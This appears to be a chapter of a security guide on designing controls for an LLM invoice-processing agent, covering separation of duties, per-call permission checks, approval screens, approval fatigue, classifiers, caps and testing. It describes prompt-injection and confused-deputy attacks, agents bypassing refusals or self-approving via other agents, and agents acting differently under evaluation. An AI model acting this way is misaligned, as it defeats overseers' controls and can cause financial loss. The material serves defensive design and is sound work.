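Accountants had long divided duties between people, and in a 1987 paper David Clark of MIT and David Wilson of the accounting firm Ernst and Whinney brought the practice into computer security. They argued that businesses worry more about fraud and error than about secrecy, which had preoccupied the military. A company should split a purchase into ordering, recording the delivery, recording the invoice and authorising payment, and give the steps to different people so that fraud requires collusion. The paper led to a three-day workshop that October, according to NIST's *Report of the Invitational Workshop on Integrity Policy in Computer Information Systems*.

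The six agencies apply the idea to agents by recommending roles such as "Orchestrator", "Reader" and "Actuator", with clear boundaries and delegations that expire. They don't define the roles, but the names suggest that the orchestrator assigns work, the reader takes in information and the actuator carries out actions. The dual-model pattern makes a similar split inside one agent, but these roles also have separate identities and permissions.

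People can't approve their own requests under this arrangement, but agents may be able to, because they can route approvals through one another, according to an industry analysis cited by Jing. *AuthorityLens* (2026) counts how many *principals*, meaning people or programs that hold authority, must act together to bring about an outcome. Placing a reviewer on an existing route to that outcome raises the number. Starting a helper agent with the same rights as the first agent doesn't, because the helper can do the same harm alone. Adding agents can even make matters worse. If ten agents can each schedule any payment, a thief has ten agents to target and needs to compromise only one.

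*L3M* (2026), a system for running agents, builds some of the separation of permissions and duties into its software. An agent can grant rights to the agents it creates but never to itself. In one pattern for building programs, one agent can write or change a program and another can run it, but neither can do both. The approval between these two steps specifies the exact bytes of the program.

### Checking every call

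Each agent first needs its own identity. The six agencies recommend separate cryptographic keys or certificates for each agent, and a registry of approved agents that the company regularly compares with the agents that are running. Agents that share a key look the same in the logs, and anyone who steals the key gets the rights of all of them. The logs should record the clerk as well as the agent.

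Agents should not write to those logs themselves. Programs that write to one file at once can lose records even when none of them is malicious. In Jing's measurements, 9.66% of records disappeared with two writers and 31.32% with eight. The company should have a single program write the log and should test that program under load.

For permissions, the software needs something definite to compare with each call. *A Formal Security Framework for MCP-Based AI Agents* (2026) proposes signed tokens that name a tool, its permitted arguments, the type of operation and an expiry time. With such tokens, the invoice system's payment software could check a call like this:

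1. The certificate belongs to an agent in the registry.
2. The clerk behind the request may start payments.
3. The token names this tool, and the supplier, order and amount fall within its limits.
4. The token has not expired, and nobody has used it before.
5. If any check fails, or no rule covers the call, the software refuses it.

The last step is *default refusal*, in which the software refuses every tool that isn't on a list of names. Guidance from AWS and the SANS Institute, reported by Help Net Security, calls this the most critical architectural pattern for agent security because it still works when the model is misbehaving or the prompt is poisoned. It also reduces the harm from mislabelled tools. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) notes that a dangerous tool with a harmless label may escape a rule written for dangerous tools,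 but the label matters less when tools are allowed by name.

Checking permissions on every call, instead of once at start-up, would have stopped the attacker in the support-ticket example from using old decisions. These checks take almost no time if they are fixed rules. *Governed MCP* (2026) measured 11.3 microseconds for its rule checks and log entry, and 358 milliseconds for a check by a small language model. If the invoice system made 20,000 calls a month, the rules would take about a quarter of a second and the model about two hours.

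An approval should also cover only one exact action. Jing's first version checked only a description of the action, so an agent could change the file after approval. A later version blocked only 77.8% of attempts to reuse an approval until each approval was limited to one use. In the invoice system, approval of a $4,800 payment to Harlow Paper for order 7731 should not cover a payment of $4,900 or a second payment of $4,800.

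Delegations have to end too. The six agencies want credentials that expire when the job is complete, and a recorded chain showing who granted each right to whom. A token for today's payment run could expire after an hour, so that anyone who found it tomorrow could not use it. No agent should be able to change its own rights, even indirectly by editing the file that holds the rules or asking another agent to make the change.

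*Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (2026) points out that any kind of enforcement can stop only the actions that pass through it. If an agent can run scripts, a check on tool calls may detect only that the agent is trying to run one. *ActPlane* (2026) enforces rules in the operating system, where the script's own actions are visible. On its developers' benchmark, it resolved 2.0–3.2 times as many policy violations as the alternatives, which included FIDES, and agents' work took 1.9% longer. The patching agent needs a similar form of enforcement. The invoice agent runs no scripts, so checks on its tool calls cover nearly everything it can do.

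Jing's full design combined a planner, a policy gate, an executor and an auditor. It cut the attack success rate from 98.3% to 7.7%, but it also refused 11.1% of legitimate operations. A version without the operating system's sandbox still let through 30.8% of attacks. Jing built both the system and the benchmark, so the results need independent confirmation. The benchmark found four faults in the system that no review of the design had found.

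*The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) reviews another system, the Open Agent Passport, in which checking each call against a strict policy cut attackers' success rate from 74.6% to 0%. That result assumes nobody has compromised the software enforcing the policy. The company should therefore keep that software and its rules where no agent has write access.

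### Mandatory access control for agents

Under *discretionary* access control, whoever creates a file can decide who else may use it. Under *mandatory* access control, the system instead enforces central rules on everyone. *Taming Various Privilege Escalation in LLM-Based Agent Systems* (Ji, Wu and colleagues, 2026) adapts mandatory access control to agents in a system called SEAgent. The paper counts any action beyond the minimum needed for the user's request as privilege escalation.

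SEAgent works in five steps:

1. Before anyone uses the system, a model proposes labels for every tool, agent and document store, and people correct them. The labels record, for example, whether a tool reads or writes, how sensitive its action is and whether its output is trustworthy.
2. While the agents work, SEAgent keeps a graph of which agent, tool or store passed information to which.
3. Before each tool call, it compares the graph with a set of rules. One rule refuses a sensitive write if unfiltered outside text came earlier on the path, however many agents lie between.
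4. The first matching rule decides whether to allow the call, refuse it or ask the user. If no rule matches, SEAgent allows the call.
5. After each round, it clears the graph and the agents' contexts. A separate memory component brings back relevant earlier entries together with their origins, so an old email still counts as an email.

SEAgent's design covers direct and indirect prompt injection, poisoned stores, untrusted agents and confused deputies. In the paper's example of a confused deputy, a user installs a search agent from an outside repository. The search agent has no access to the door lock, but its hidden instructions make it ask the other agents to unlock the front door, and the lock agent does so. SEAgent blocks this because the path to the lock starts with an unverified agent.

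Ji and colleagues compared it with an undefended agent and with IsolateGPT, which keeps tools apart and follows a plan. They extended InjecAgent, a benchmark of injection attacks, with poisoned stores. IsolateGPT's result on this benchmark depends on whether the poisoned text reaches its planning component or the component that runs a tool.

| Attack success rate | No defence | IsolateGPT | SEAgent |
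|---|---|---|---|
| AgentDojo, all four environments | 39.14% | 0.82% | 0% |
| Poisoned store, financial harm | 49.67% | 51.06% or 3.27% | 0% |
| Poisoned store, physical harm | 80.00% | 54.55% or 4.71% | 0% |
| Poisoned store, harm to data security | 58.29% | 42.98% or 5.88% | 0% |

The zeros are not very surprising, because all these attacks follow a pattern that the rules prohibit, so correct labels should block every one. No large benchmark exists for untrusted agents or confused deputies, and the evidence on them is a case study. The researchers argue that separating users' histories stops malicious users, but they did not test this.

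The overhead was mostly small. Comparing the graph with the rules took 3–6 milliseconds on average. With the memory component on, SEAgent chose the right tool calls 68.29% of the time, against 72.97% for the undefended agent. The gap was wider on tasks that needed two tools, at 50.00% against 74.39%. Short tasks took longer, 5.79 seconds instead of 1.83 when one tool was enough. In longer conversations between several agents, the memory component saved about a third of the tokens or more, because agents no longer carried their whole history.

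SEAgent raised only two false alarms in the single-agent tests. In both, the agent had read Wikipedia and then tried to record health data or book an appointment. That is close to the invoice agent's routine work, which is to read outside text and then schedule a payment. The rule in step 3 would refuse every invoice. The company would need an exception for the short form after ordinary software has checked its fields, and much of the security would then depend on that exception. The attacks and the usefulness measurements also came from different benchmarks, so the tests don't show how much usefulness was lost in reaching zero successful attacks on the same tasks.

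The researchers assume that agents overreach only when an attacker prompts them, which leaves out cases like the gym's. Allowing calls that match no rule is a weak default for those cases. A company that adopts the graph should refuse such calls by default, though its staff will then spend time adding rules for legitimate work.

### A permission table for the invoice agent

The company can now give each part of the invoice system a role. No row in this table combines reading suppliers' text with the power to change bank details:

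| Role | Suppliers' text | Supplier register | Payments | Outgoing mail |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator: ordinary software | Moves emails to the reader | None | Passes checked forms to the actuator | None |
| Reader: a model, one email at a time | Reads it and fills in the form | None | None | None |
| Summariser: a model, one supplier at a time | Reads emails and that supplier's contract | None | None | Drafts for a clerk |
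| Actuator: the payment software | None | Looks up bank details | Schedules payments that match an order | None |
| Mail clerk | Reads it | Requests a change by supplier number | Starts the payment run | Sends |
| Register clerk | None | Changes bank and contact details | None | None |

The table includes people because a thief who can't fool the agent will try to fool a clerk. When a supplier writes that it has changed banks, the mail clerk enters only the supplier number in a request. The register clerk calls the phone number on record and gets the new account details on that call, without opening the email. The register clerk also maintains suppliers' contact details, so nobody who reads suppliers' emails can change that phone number. If each request takes five minutes, 15 changes a month cost an extra $62.50 in clerks' time.

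The same language model can serve as both reader and summariser, because the separation comes from the credentials and the context. The company therefore needs two identities and two separate sessions.

The team can test the table by supposing that each role in turn has become hostile. A hijacked reader can cause at most a wrong amount, and a hijacked summariser can mislead only a clerk who, like the summariser, cannot change the register. A dishonest register clerk could enter a friend's account. The software should therefore accept a change only if a mail clerk has requested it, and should hold the first payment to the new account until the head of accounts releases it.

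The payment software is the exception, because a thief who controls it can instruct the bank directly. The company should keep models and free text out of it, and ask the bank to enforce its own limits. If the company later replaces the orchestrator with an agent, that agent should see only the checked fields of each form, so that the emails don't reach a component that can start payments.

### Approval by several agents

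The six agencies recommend requiring approval from several agents for actions with moderate stakes, and from a person as well when the stakes are high. If two approving agents each wrongly pass 1% of bad payments and their errors are independent, both will pass 0.01% of bad payments. But if the second agent passes half of the bad payments that the first one passes, both will pass 0.5%.

For two approvers with the same error rate *p*, the general formula is:

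P(both err) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

Here ρ is the correlation between their errors, which is 0 if they are independent and 1 if they always err together.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured this correlation by giving nine models from seven developers 1,000 questions about whether one sentence follows from another. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *k* judges with average correlation ρ are worth k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) independent ones, so the nine were worth 2.18. All nine were wrong on 51 questions, but if their errors had been independent, the expected number would have been less than one. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time, whereas equally accurate independent judges would almost never have been wrong when they all agreed. The majority vote was no more accurate than the best single model.

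*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that ten judges were worth 3.51 independent ones, which implies a correlation of about 0.21. Using models from different families or changing the prompt style did not remove the shared errors. Applied to the approving agents, these correlations give:

| Errors of the two approvers | ρ | Bad payments that pass both, per 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Independent | 0 | 1 |
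| As in *Agreement Overstates Evidence* | 0.21 | 21 |
| As in Kohli's test | 0.39 | 40 |
| Second errs half the times the first does | 0.49 | 50 |
| Identical | 1 | 100 |

The middle rows are rough estimates. Kohli's models got about a third of the questions wrong, and nobody knows whether the correlation would be the same for payment checks with an error rate of 1%. But a company would need strong evidence before assuming that the top row applies.

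Dividing duties between the two best models may not help, because they may make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared 71 models on multiple-choice questions. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. More accurate models had more strongly correlated errors, even when they came from different companies. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), models that failed agreed on the wrong answer 87% of the time. A vote among 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%.

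Running one model twice removes only part of its error. When small models estimated unknown quantities in *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), the random variation between runs was independent and averaged out, but each model's typical error on each question remained. Different models also shared much of that error, with a correlation of roughly 0.64–0.67 on the more robust measures.

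Some pairs of language models share far fewer wrong answers than others. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) gives four illustrative pairs, for which a measure of this overlap ranged from 0.021 to 0.465. It is therefore worth testing several pairs before choosing one.

These studies involve honest mistakes. An attacker can write one email to mislead both approvers, so their errors under attack could be more strongly linked. The second approver should therefore work from different information where possible. If it sees only the form and the purchase order, the supplier's prose can't influence it directly, but ordinary software can compare those two without error. For the invoice agent, a second model is mainly useful for reading the scans again. Software then compares the two resulting forms and sends any disagreement to a clerk.

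A second approver also blocks more legitimate work. If each agent wrongly refuses 1% of the 4,000 monthly invoices, one agent holds up 40. Two agents that make errors independently hold up about 80, and two agents that share half their errors hold up 60.

The company can measure the benefit on old invoices for which it knows the right answers. Suppose the first model misreads 20 out of 2,000 and the second misreads 24. If their errors were independent, they would overlap on fewer than one invoice on average. If the two models make the same mistake on five, comparing the forms catches 15 of the first model's 20 errors. The company can weigh that against the price of the extra calls and the clerks' time.

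## Deciding which actions need a person's approval

Even with divided permissions, the invoice system can take actions that the company wouldn't want to go unseen, such as paying a large sum or making the first payment to a changed account. The usual safeguard is to make the software wait for a person's approval. How much protection this gives depends on what the screen shows, how much time the person has and the consequences of refusing.

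### What approval can and cannot do

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) describes a user who asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send the outside auditor only the summary totals. An injection in a vendor's note leads the agent to copy the raw invoice rows into a file called `report.csv`. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. Even a careful person would probably approve, because the tool is permitted, the auditor is an approved recipient and the file name is ordinary.

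To catch this, the person has to see facts that the attacker didn't write, in this case the user's own restriction and a record of which data went into the file. The same applies to the invoice agent. If the approval screen shows only the form that the model filled in from an email, the clerk has nothing to compare the supplier's figure with. The clerk also needs to see the amount on the purchase order, which comes from the company's own records.

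The clerk also needs enough time to refuse a payment without causing other problems. If a payment reaches the clerk an hour before it is due, refusing it may mean a late fee and an angry supplier, so the company should send payments for approval about five days before the due date. The company also has to stop the agent from getting around a refusal. According to *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026), a paper on how software practitioners make permission decisions, agents try to find another route after a user denies a request. The invoice software should record the refusal against the invoice, so that the agent can't submit the same payment again in a different form.

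### Approval fatigue

The best measurements of how people respond to approval requests come from coding agents, which ask for permission far more often than an accounts system would. Claude Code originally asked before it ran a command or changed a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reported that users accepted 93% of these prompts, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* put the figure at 97% in August 2026. These rates don't prove that users were careless, because most of the commands were probably safe. But users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude presented for approval, so they do refuse when a question gets their attention.

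Anthropic also ran an experiment with 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the research vendor replaced one permission prompt with a request to run a clearly dangerous command. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. They blocked about 17% of the dangerous commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a real developer. Anthropic also sells the automated alternative it was testing. The drop during the session is more informative than the average because the stakes were low throughout.

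Many users stop reading approval prompts. In *Options, Not Clicks* (2026), 13 of 16 participants said they used "Always Allow" just to dismiss prompts, and only three read prompts carefully. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of agents mishandling files and found that problems with user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had approved actions automatically, and in 31 the prompt showed a command but not its effect on the files.

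*Automation bias*, the tendency to trust an automated system's output too much and check it too little, is a problem as well as fatigue. Li, Dai and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure?*, gave 303 people tasks such as choosing a job candidate, with help from agents that the researchers had secretly compromised. When the only warning was a notice at the start, participants spotted something odd in 8.6% of cases. An alert that interrupted their work raised this to 25%. The alerts helped most where checking was easy. For a cover letter, the share rose from 6.3% to 40%, but for handling email it rose only from 9.3% to 15%. The paper gives two different sets of group sizes, so the exact gaps are uncertain.

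People also approve actions because they seem helpful. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, people without a software background supervised a simulated assistant through 18 actions, seven of which went beyond what the user had asked for. Participants who had to decide on every action approved 40% of those seven. Most of these participants approved a phone call to the airport to confirm a flight, and about a third let the assistant read their bank transactions. Eighteen prompts are too few for fatigue to explain much of this.

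### Sorting actions into allow, approve and forbid

A company can save its staff's attention by deciding in advance which actions are worth it. For each tool call that changes something, the team considers whether the company could undo it, how much money or data it moves, and who receives it. Then it sorts the calls:

1. Forbid whatever the task never requires.
2. Allow actions that are small, reversible and go to a known recipient.
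3. Send the rest for approval, provided that the reviewer has something independent to check them against.
4. Count the approvals this produces in a month. If the staff don't have time for them, add a limit that makes some of them safe to allow, or remove the power.

For the invoice agent, this could give:

| Action | Can the company undo it? | Tier |
|---|---|---|
| Answer a clerk's question about a contract | Nothing to undo | Allow |
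| Schedule a payment of up to $10,000 that matches an order, to an unchanged account | Yes, until the money leaves | Allow |
| Schedule a payment over $10,000 | Yes, until the money leaves, but a mistake costs more | Approve |
| Make the first payment to a changed account | Often not, once a thief has the money | Approve, after a phone call |
| Send a drafted email to a supplier | No | Approve |
| Change bank details, pay without a matching order, or write to an address that isn't on file | Often not | Forbid |

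The company's staff can still take actions that are forbidden to the agent, as the register clerk does when changing bank details. Claude Code has a similar tier of "hard denies", which includes sending code or secrets to outside destinations. A user who wants to send them anyway has to leave the automatic mode or run the command personally.

The counting step is there because it is easy to put too many actions in the middle tier. In the study with the simulated assistant, one group wrote its own "allow", "ask" or "never" rules for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data. Of their 140 rules, 114 were "ask". This put off the decision until the agent was working, when they approved 67% of the excessive actions they were asked about. Of the 148 excessive actions that went ahead in this group, a person had approved 133. The group blocked less than the people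 who had to decide on everything, although the researcher didn't assign all of its members at random.

A limited permission can replace some repeated approvals. *Options, Not Clicks* presents a system that reuses an approval only within a set boundary, such as emails to one company's addresses. The head of accounts could, for example, approve rent payments of up to $12,000 a month to a landlord's usual account until December. The payment software enforces those limits and sends any payment outside them to a person for approval.

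### Designing the approval screen

Hossain and colleagues tested four screens on 80 volunteers, who each judged 12 requests, half of them malicious:

| Screen | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 s |
| Exact details of the action added | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 s |
| User's original rule and a log of events added | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 s |
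| Same facts, arranged around the consequence | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 s |

Most of the improvement came from giving reviewers more facts. The last screen quotes the user's rule, shows the exact tool, file and recipient, and adds one sentence connecting the file's history to the pending action. It doesn't indicate whether the action breaks the rule. Its advantage over the log may be due to chance, because the adjusted estimate ranges from 19.7 points fewer unsafe approvals to 3.8 points more. Where the violation depended on several linked steps, reviewers did equally badly with both screens, making 7 unsafe approvals out of 30 with each.

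The invoice company can apply these findings to a payment of $14,200 to Harlow Paper, whose bank account has recently changed:

| On the screen | Value | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Company's rule | Payments over $10,000 and first payments to changed accounts need approval | Head of accounts |
| Amount requested | $14,200 | Supplier's email |
| Amount allowed | $14,500 | Order 7802, opened by purchasing |
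| Account | Ends in 4471, changed six days ago | Supplier register |
| Check on the account | Harlow confirmed it by phone | Register clerk's entry |
| If approved | $14,200 leaves on Friday; staff can cancel until Thursday at 4 pm | Payment software |

The source column shows the clerk which values an outsider could have chosen. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies similarly want agents to show where key parts of a response came from. The last row follows a suggestion in *Let the Agent Do It?* that prompts should show whether the user can recover from an action.

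An approval screen can mislead the person reading it, so ordinary software should build the screen from the company's records and leave out any summary written by the model or text written by the supplier. The approval then applies only to the values shown.

The approver can't tell from a screen whether Harlow really changed its bank. A thief who controls Harlow's mailbox can answer every question the company emails to it, so the register clerk has to call the phone number already on record before the payment appears on the approval screen.

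The software behind the consequence screen labels an action as allowed, a violation or "unknown", where "unknown" means that part of the history is missing. The six agencies advise that agents should stop and escalate to a person when uncertain. For example, if the system can't read an order number, it holds the payment and shows a clerk the scan. If nobody answers, the payment stays on hold. Blocking unknown cases also stops some legitimate tasks, and it stops more of them as records get worse. In a test with incomplete records, it reduced the share of legitimate tasks completed to 76.7%.

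### What approval costs the invoice company

Suppose the company could have a person review every payment for 30 seconds before approving it. Alternatively, the person could review only the 15 first payments to changed accounts and the 105 payments over $10,000, for five minutes each. At the earlier rate of 20 hostile emails a month, each with a 1% chance of success, 0.2 hostile proposals a month reach the queue on average.

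| | Every payment | Changed accounts and large sums |
|---|---|---|
| Cases a month | 4,000 | 120 |
| Time for each | 30 seconds | 5 minutes |
| Total time a month | 33 hours | 10 hours |
| Cost at $50 an hour | $1,667 | $500 |
| Hostile proposals | 1 in 20,000 | 1 in 600 |

Requiring approval for every payment takes more than three times as much of the clerk's time in total as requiring it for only some, and leaves a tenth as long for each one. That is 30 seconds per payment, slightly less than the median time people took with either of the fuller screens in the experiment. Under both policies, a hostile proposal arrives about once every five months. Between hostile proposals, the clerk approves about 20,000 genuine payments if every payment needs approval, and about 600 if only some do.

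A hostile proposal reaches the smaller queue only if it meets the queue's criteria. A thief who guesses the approval limit will request slightly less, such as $9,900. No person reviews that request, so only the purchase order and the supplier register limit the loss.

One in 600 is still much rarer than in the experiment, where half of the requests were malicious. The company could add two harmless test cases a month to raise the share of suspicious cases to about 1 in 55. Li and colleagues found some support for this. More than 90% of the participants who had received reminders or alerts and noticed an attack said they would be more cautious in future, though the researchers didn't check whether they were.

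Even a good approval process is no substitute for taking a power away from the system. Suppose the company had kept its first sketch, in which a successful change of bank details costs $40,000, and relied on a screen that lets through 24% of unsafe requests. The expected loss would be 0.2 × 0.24 × $40,000, or about $1,900 a month, compared with $250 for letting clerks make the changes by phone.

### Classifiers that replace routine prompts

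*How Agents Ask for Permission* (Michael and Roesner, 2026) examined five commercial agents and found that they often make users choose between frequent prompts and automatic reviewers that offer little transparency or control. Anthropic has moved towards automatic review. *Auto mode for Claude Code* (Anthropic, 2026) announced the feature as a preview in March, and it was available to all users by July. In August it became the default for new sessions on individual and team plans. By November, according to the *Claude Code Complete User Handbook* (2026), interactive sessions on every plan started in auto mode.

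In this mode, Claude Code can read files and edit the user's project files without a check, because version control lets the user review the edits later. Most other actions go to a classifier, a second model that judges each action before it runs. The classifier receives the user's messages and the agent's tool calls, but not the agent's explanations or the results of the tools. This keeps injected text away from the classifier and prevents the agent from arguing for a bad action. When the classifier blocks an action, the agent looks for a safer way. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, the software goes back to asking a person.

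In early tests the classifier blocked only 0.4% of 10,000 ordinary actions, but it missed 17% of 52 dangerous ones taken from real sessions. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the classifier had identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. In the later experiment it blocked 89% of the commands shown to the testers. Apollo Research, a company that tests AI safety, attacked the classifier with synthetic examples, and it missed 12% of them at first and 7% after improvements. Anthropic reported these figures itself. It still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems.

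When a classifier only flags actions for a person to review, the person can still approve them by mistake. In the study with the simulated assistant, a model reviewed the actions for one group and flagged all seven excessive ones, yet participants approved 46% of them. Blocking actions automatically works better. Hossain and colleagues used the records behind their screen to do this with two small models. Harmful actions went through in 6 and 7 of 120 malicious runs, compared with 52 and 58 without the block, and each agent completed four fewer of its 120 legitimate runs.

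The invoice company needs a classifier less than a software team does, because its consent to a payment is a purchase order, which ordinary software can look up without interpreting anyone's words. A classifier could be useful for drafted emails, where no simple rule can determine whether a sentence reveals too much.

### Undo windows and spending caps

An *undo window* delays the final step so that the company can still cancel. The payment software could hold each payment for two working days before sending it to the bank, which costs nothing if the invoice isn't due yet. But a delay helps only if someone learns something during it, so when a supplier's account changes, the software could text the phone number on record. If the change was false, the real supplier has two days to object. The same idea hardly works for email, because the company can't take back a competitor's prices once the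 recipient has read them.

A *spending cap* limits the total loss and needs no attention until the system reaches it. The company could apply its $10,000 limit to each supplier's weekly total, so that nobody can avoid approval by splitting a large invoice into small ones. It could also cap daily spending. With 190 invoices a day averaging $1,500, normal spending is about $285,000, so a $400,000 cap would stop a run that had gone badly wrong. Busy days at the end of the month might also exceed the cap, and if staff raise it every time without looking, it becomes another prompt that people click through.

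| Control | What it does well | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Approval by a person | Judges cases that no rule covers | The reviewer gets tired or trusts the screen too much |
| Classifier | Checks every action with the same care, however long the session | Mistakes a vague remark for consent |
| Undo window | Gives time for new information to arrive | Nobody looks, or the harm happens at once |
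| Spending cap | Limits the loss whatever the cause | Allows any theft below the cap |

For payments, the cap and the window should do most of the work, with approval for the 120 cases.

### The illusion of oversight

The Frontier Model Forum supports requiring confirmation for high-stakes or irreversible actions, but worries that prompts create "the illusion of oversight" when people ignore or click through them. Some evidence supports this concern. Participants supervising the simulated assistant felt equally in control under all three designs, including the one that blocked the fewest excessive actions. In the study by Li and colleagues, people who missed the attack often trusted the agent more after seeing security alerts, because they took the alerts as a sign that the system was well protected.

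The illusion can also affect managers. If a company records "a clerk approves each payment" as the control for a threat, it may drop the purchase-order check or raise the agent's limits. When money goes missing, the clerk who approved the payment gets the blame, even though the information on the screen made it almost impossible to decide correctly.

Approval can still be useful, but the company needs to measure how often its clerks catch bad requests. Real attacks are too rare for this, so it can use the planted test cases instead. If the clerks miss most of them, the company should improve the screen, shorten the queue or forbid the action, since telling the clerks to pay more attention is unlikely to help.

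## Testing the design against the threat model and updating it

Planted approval requests test the clerks, but the rest of the invoice system needs tests too. Each requirement record already has a field for a test. The test method depends on whether the company met the requirement with a deterministic or a probabilistic control.

### Testing a rule

For a deterministic control, a script stands in for a fully hijacked model, as in the bank-details record. To check that no output of the model can change a supplier's bank details, it tries:

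- every tool the agent can reach, with an account number in each text field
- unusual sequences, such as creating a second supplier with the same name and then paying it
- an expired token, a token for another supplier, and the same token twice
- calls made while the software that checks permissions is switched off

The final item matters because a developer may have let calls through during an outage so that work could continue. Afterwards the tester inspects the supplier register itself, because a call can change a record and then return an error. The tester also submits some genuine invoices, because a system that refuses everything would pass every security test.

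The test should follow the wording of the requirement. For Copilot, that would have meant checking whether an outside server received anything, not just whether an image loaded from an unlisted domain.

Leaving out the model makes the test repeatable, so the company can run it before every release. It also avoids the problem, raised by the Australian Signals Directorate and its partner agencies, that agents may behave differently during evaluation.

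### Measuring a rate

A script cannot test whether the summariser gives clerks a fair account of an email, because that depends on the model. The company has to measure how often attacks succeed, and must first define success. It could count an attack as successful if the summary contains a claim that a person reading the visible email would not find there.

If none of *n* independent attempts succeeds, the true success rate *p* may still be above zero. The chance of a clean test is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The 95% upper bound is the rate at which a clean test would happen only 5% of the time:

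(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ −ln(0.05) / n ≈ 3/n

With the invoice agent's illustrative 20 hostile emails a month, the bound gives:

| Clean attempts | Upper bound on the success rate | Chance of at least one success in a year at that rate |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 10% | Almost 100% |
| 300 | 1% | 91% |
| 3,000 | 0.1% | 21% |
| 14,000 | 0.02% | 5% |

Even if all 300 test attacks fail, an attacker could still be likely to beat the system within a year. One success in 300 would raise the 95% upper confidence bound on the success rate per attack to about 1.6%.

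The attempts also have to be independent. If a tester makes 300 emails by rewording 30 ideas, the real bound is closer to 10% than to 1%. The bound is also weaker for each attacker goal than for the total. If the 300 attempts are split evenly across ten goals, the company has only 30 clean attempts for each. NIST, the US standards institute, suggests looking at results for each task as well as the total.

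NIST also recommends trying each attack several times, because a model's output varies between runs. According to Weights & Biases' *US AISI's findings on agent hijacking evaluations*, repetition raised the average success rate in the US institute's tests from 57% to 80%. Running the same 30 emails ten times gives a better estimate of how often those attacks succeed, but it doesn't test any others.

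### Why an adaptive attacker weakens the bound

The 3/n bound applies only to attacks like those in the test, and an attacker who learns from each failure soon moves on to different ones. Nasr and colleagues showed this with prompt sandwiching, a defence that repeats the user's request after the untrusted text. Like spotlighting, it stopped nearly all of AgentDojo's fixed attacks but very few of those from an automated search that kept revising its attempts.

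The company can run a small version of that search. A second model rewords the failed emails, the tester scores how close each came to succeeding, and the best ones go into the next round. Nasr and colleagues let their attackers use large amounts of computing to find out whether a defence could fail at all. They also checked the successes by hand, since an automated attacker can exploit a flaw in the scoring instead of beating the defence.

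If such a search finds no successful attack, that is better evidence than a test on 300 fixed emails, but no formula turns it into a bound on what a cleverer attacker could do. A company also can't match the scale of the public competition that NIST helped to analyse, in which over 400 people made more than 250,000 attempts against 13 models. It can use such results to choose a model and focus its own testing on the emails and forms it handles. It should still assume that the summariser will sometimes fail, and check that a failure can do no more than mislead a clerk who can't change the register.

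### Phased deployment and rollback

The six agencies recommend that organisations begin with limited access and autonomy, then use continuous evaluation to decide when to extend them or take them back. The invoice agent could go through these phases:

| Phase | What the system does | Condition for moving on |
|---|---|---|
| Shadow | The model fills in forms, clerks still type every invoice, and software compares the two | 3,000 forms without a wrong supplier |
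| Confirmed | A clerk checks each form before payment | Clerks catch most of the planted errors |
| Limited | Software pays matching invoices up to $1,000 without a check | Three months without an unexplained payment |
| Full | The limit rises to $10,000 | – |

With 1,500 free-text invoices a month, the shadow phase takes two months and delays the expected saving of $2,500 a month. If none of the 3,000 forms has the wrong supplier, the rate of such errors from honest mistakes is at most about 0.1%. Only about 40 hostile emails will arrive in those two months, so even if none succeeds, the attack success rate could still be 7%. The attack tests are therefore needed even if no problems appear in the shadow phase.

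So that it can roll back a change, the company keeps the last approved model version, standing instructions, forms, tool versions and permissions as one set. Restoring only the model would create a combination that nobody has tested. Staff should practise a rollback before launch, although a rollback cannot recover a payment that has already left the bank. Clerks also need to stay able to type invoices themselves, because a vendor may withdraw the older model.

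### What to log

The log needs to record the time of every tool call, the agent that made it and the clerk behind that agent, the arguments, the result, and any rule that refused the call. It also needs the versions of the model and tools and a list of the emails and documents in the context, so that staff can trace a refused call back to the email that caused it. David C suggests that companies may also want to keep the model's full input and output.

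Refused tool calls are more informative in a narrow system. The reader model has no tools, so even one attempt to call a tool is reason to check the email it was reading. Other signs of an attack appear in the forms, such as an order number containing letters, a supplier missing from the register, or an amount above the order. Suppose 2% of free-text invoices, about seven a week, fail such a check for innocent reasons. A thief who made 20 failed attempts in one week while working out the wording would raise that to 27. One who sent two emails a month wouldn't stand out unless the software also grouped failures by sender and similar wording.

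The agencies recommend rules that automatically restrict an agent's permissions when it behaves unexpectedly. For example, after three failures linked to one sender, the software could route all that sender's mail to a clerk. It shouldn't stop the whole system, because then anyone could halt the company's payments with three bad emails.

Logs create their own risks. They contain contract prices and text from attackers, so the team has to add them to the map as another data store. A model that summarises the logs for security staff also processes text from outsiders, so it needs the same limits as the model that summarises emails.

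### When to reopen the threat model

| Event | What it can change | What the team repeats |
|---|---|---|
| New tool | The possible harmful actions, and the text in the context | The list of writers, the paths and the tests of rules |
| New data source | Who can write to the context | The list of writers, the labels and the checks on new documents |
| Model upgrade | How often attacks and overreach succeed | The measured rates |
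| Wider autonomy, such as a higher payment limit | The loss before anybody makes a decision | The cost estimates and the approval tiers |
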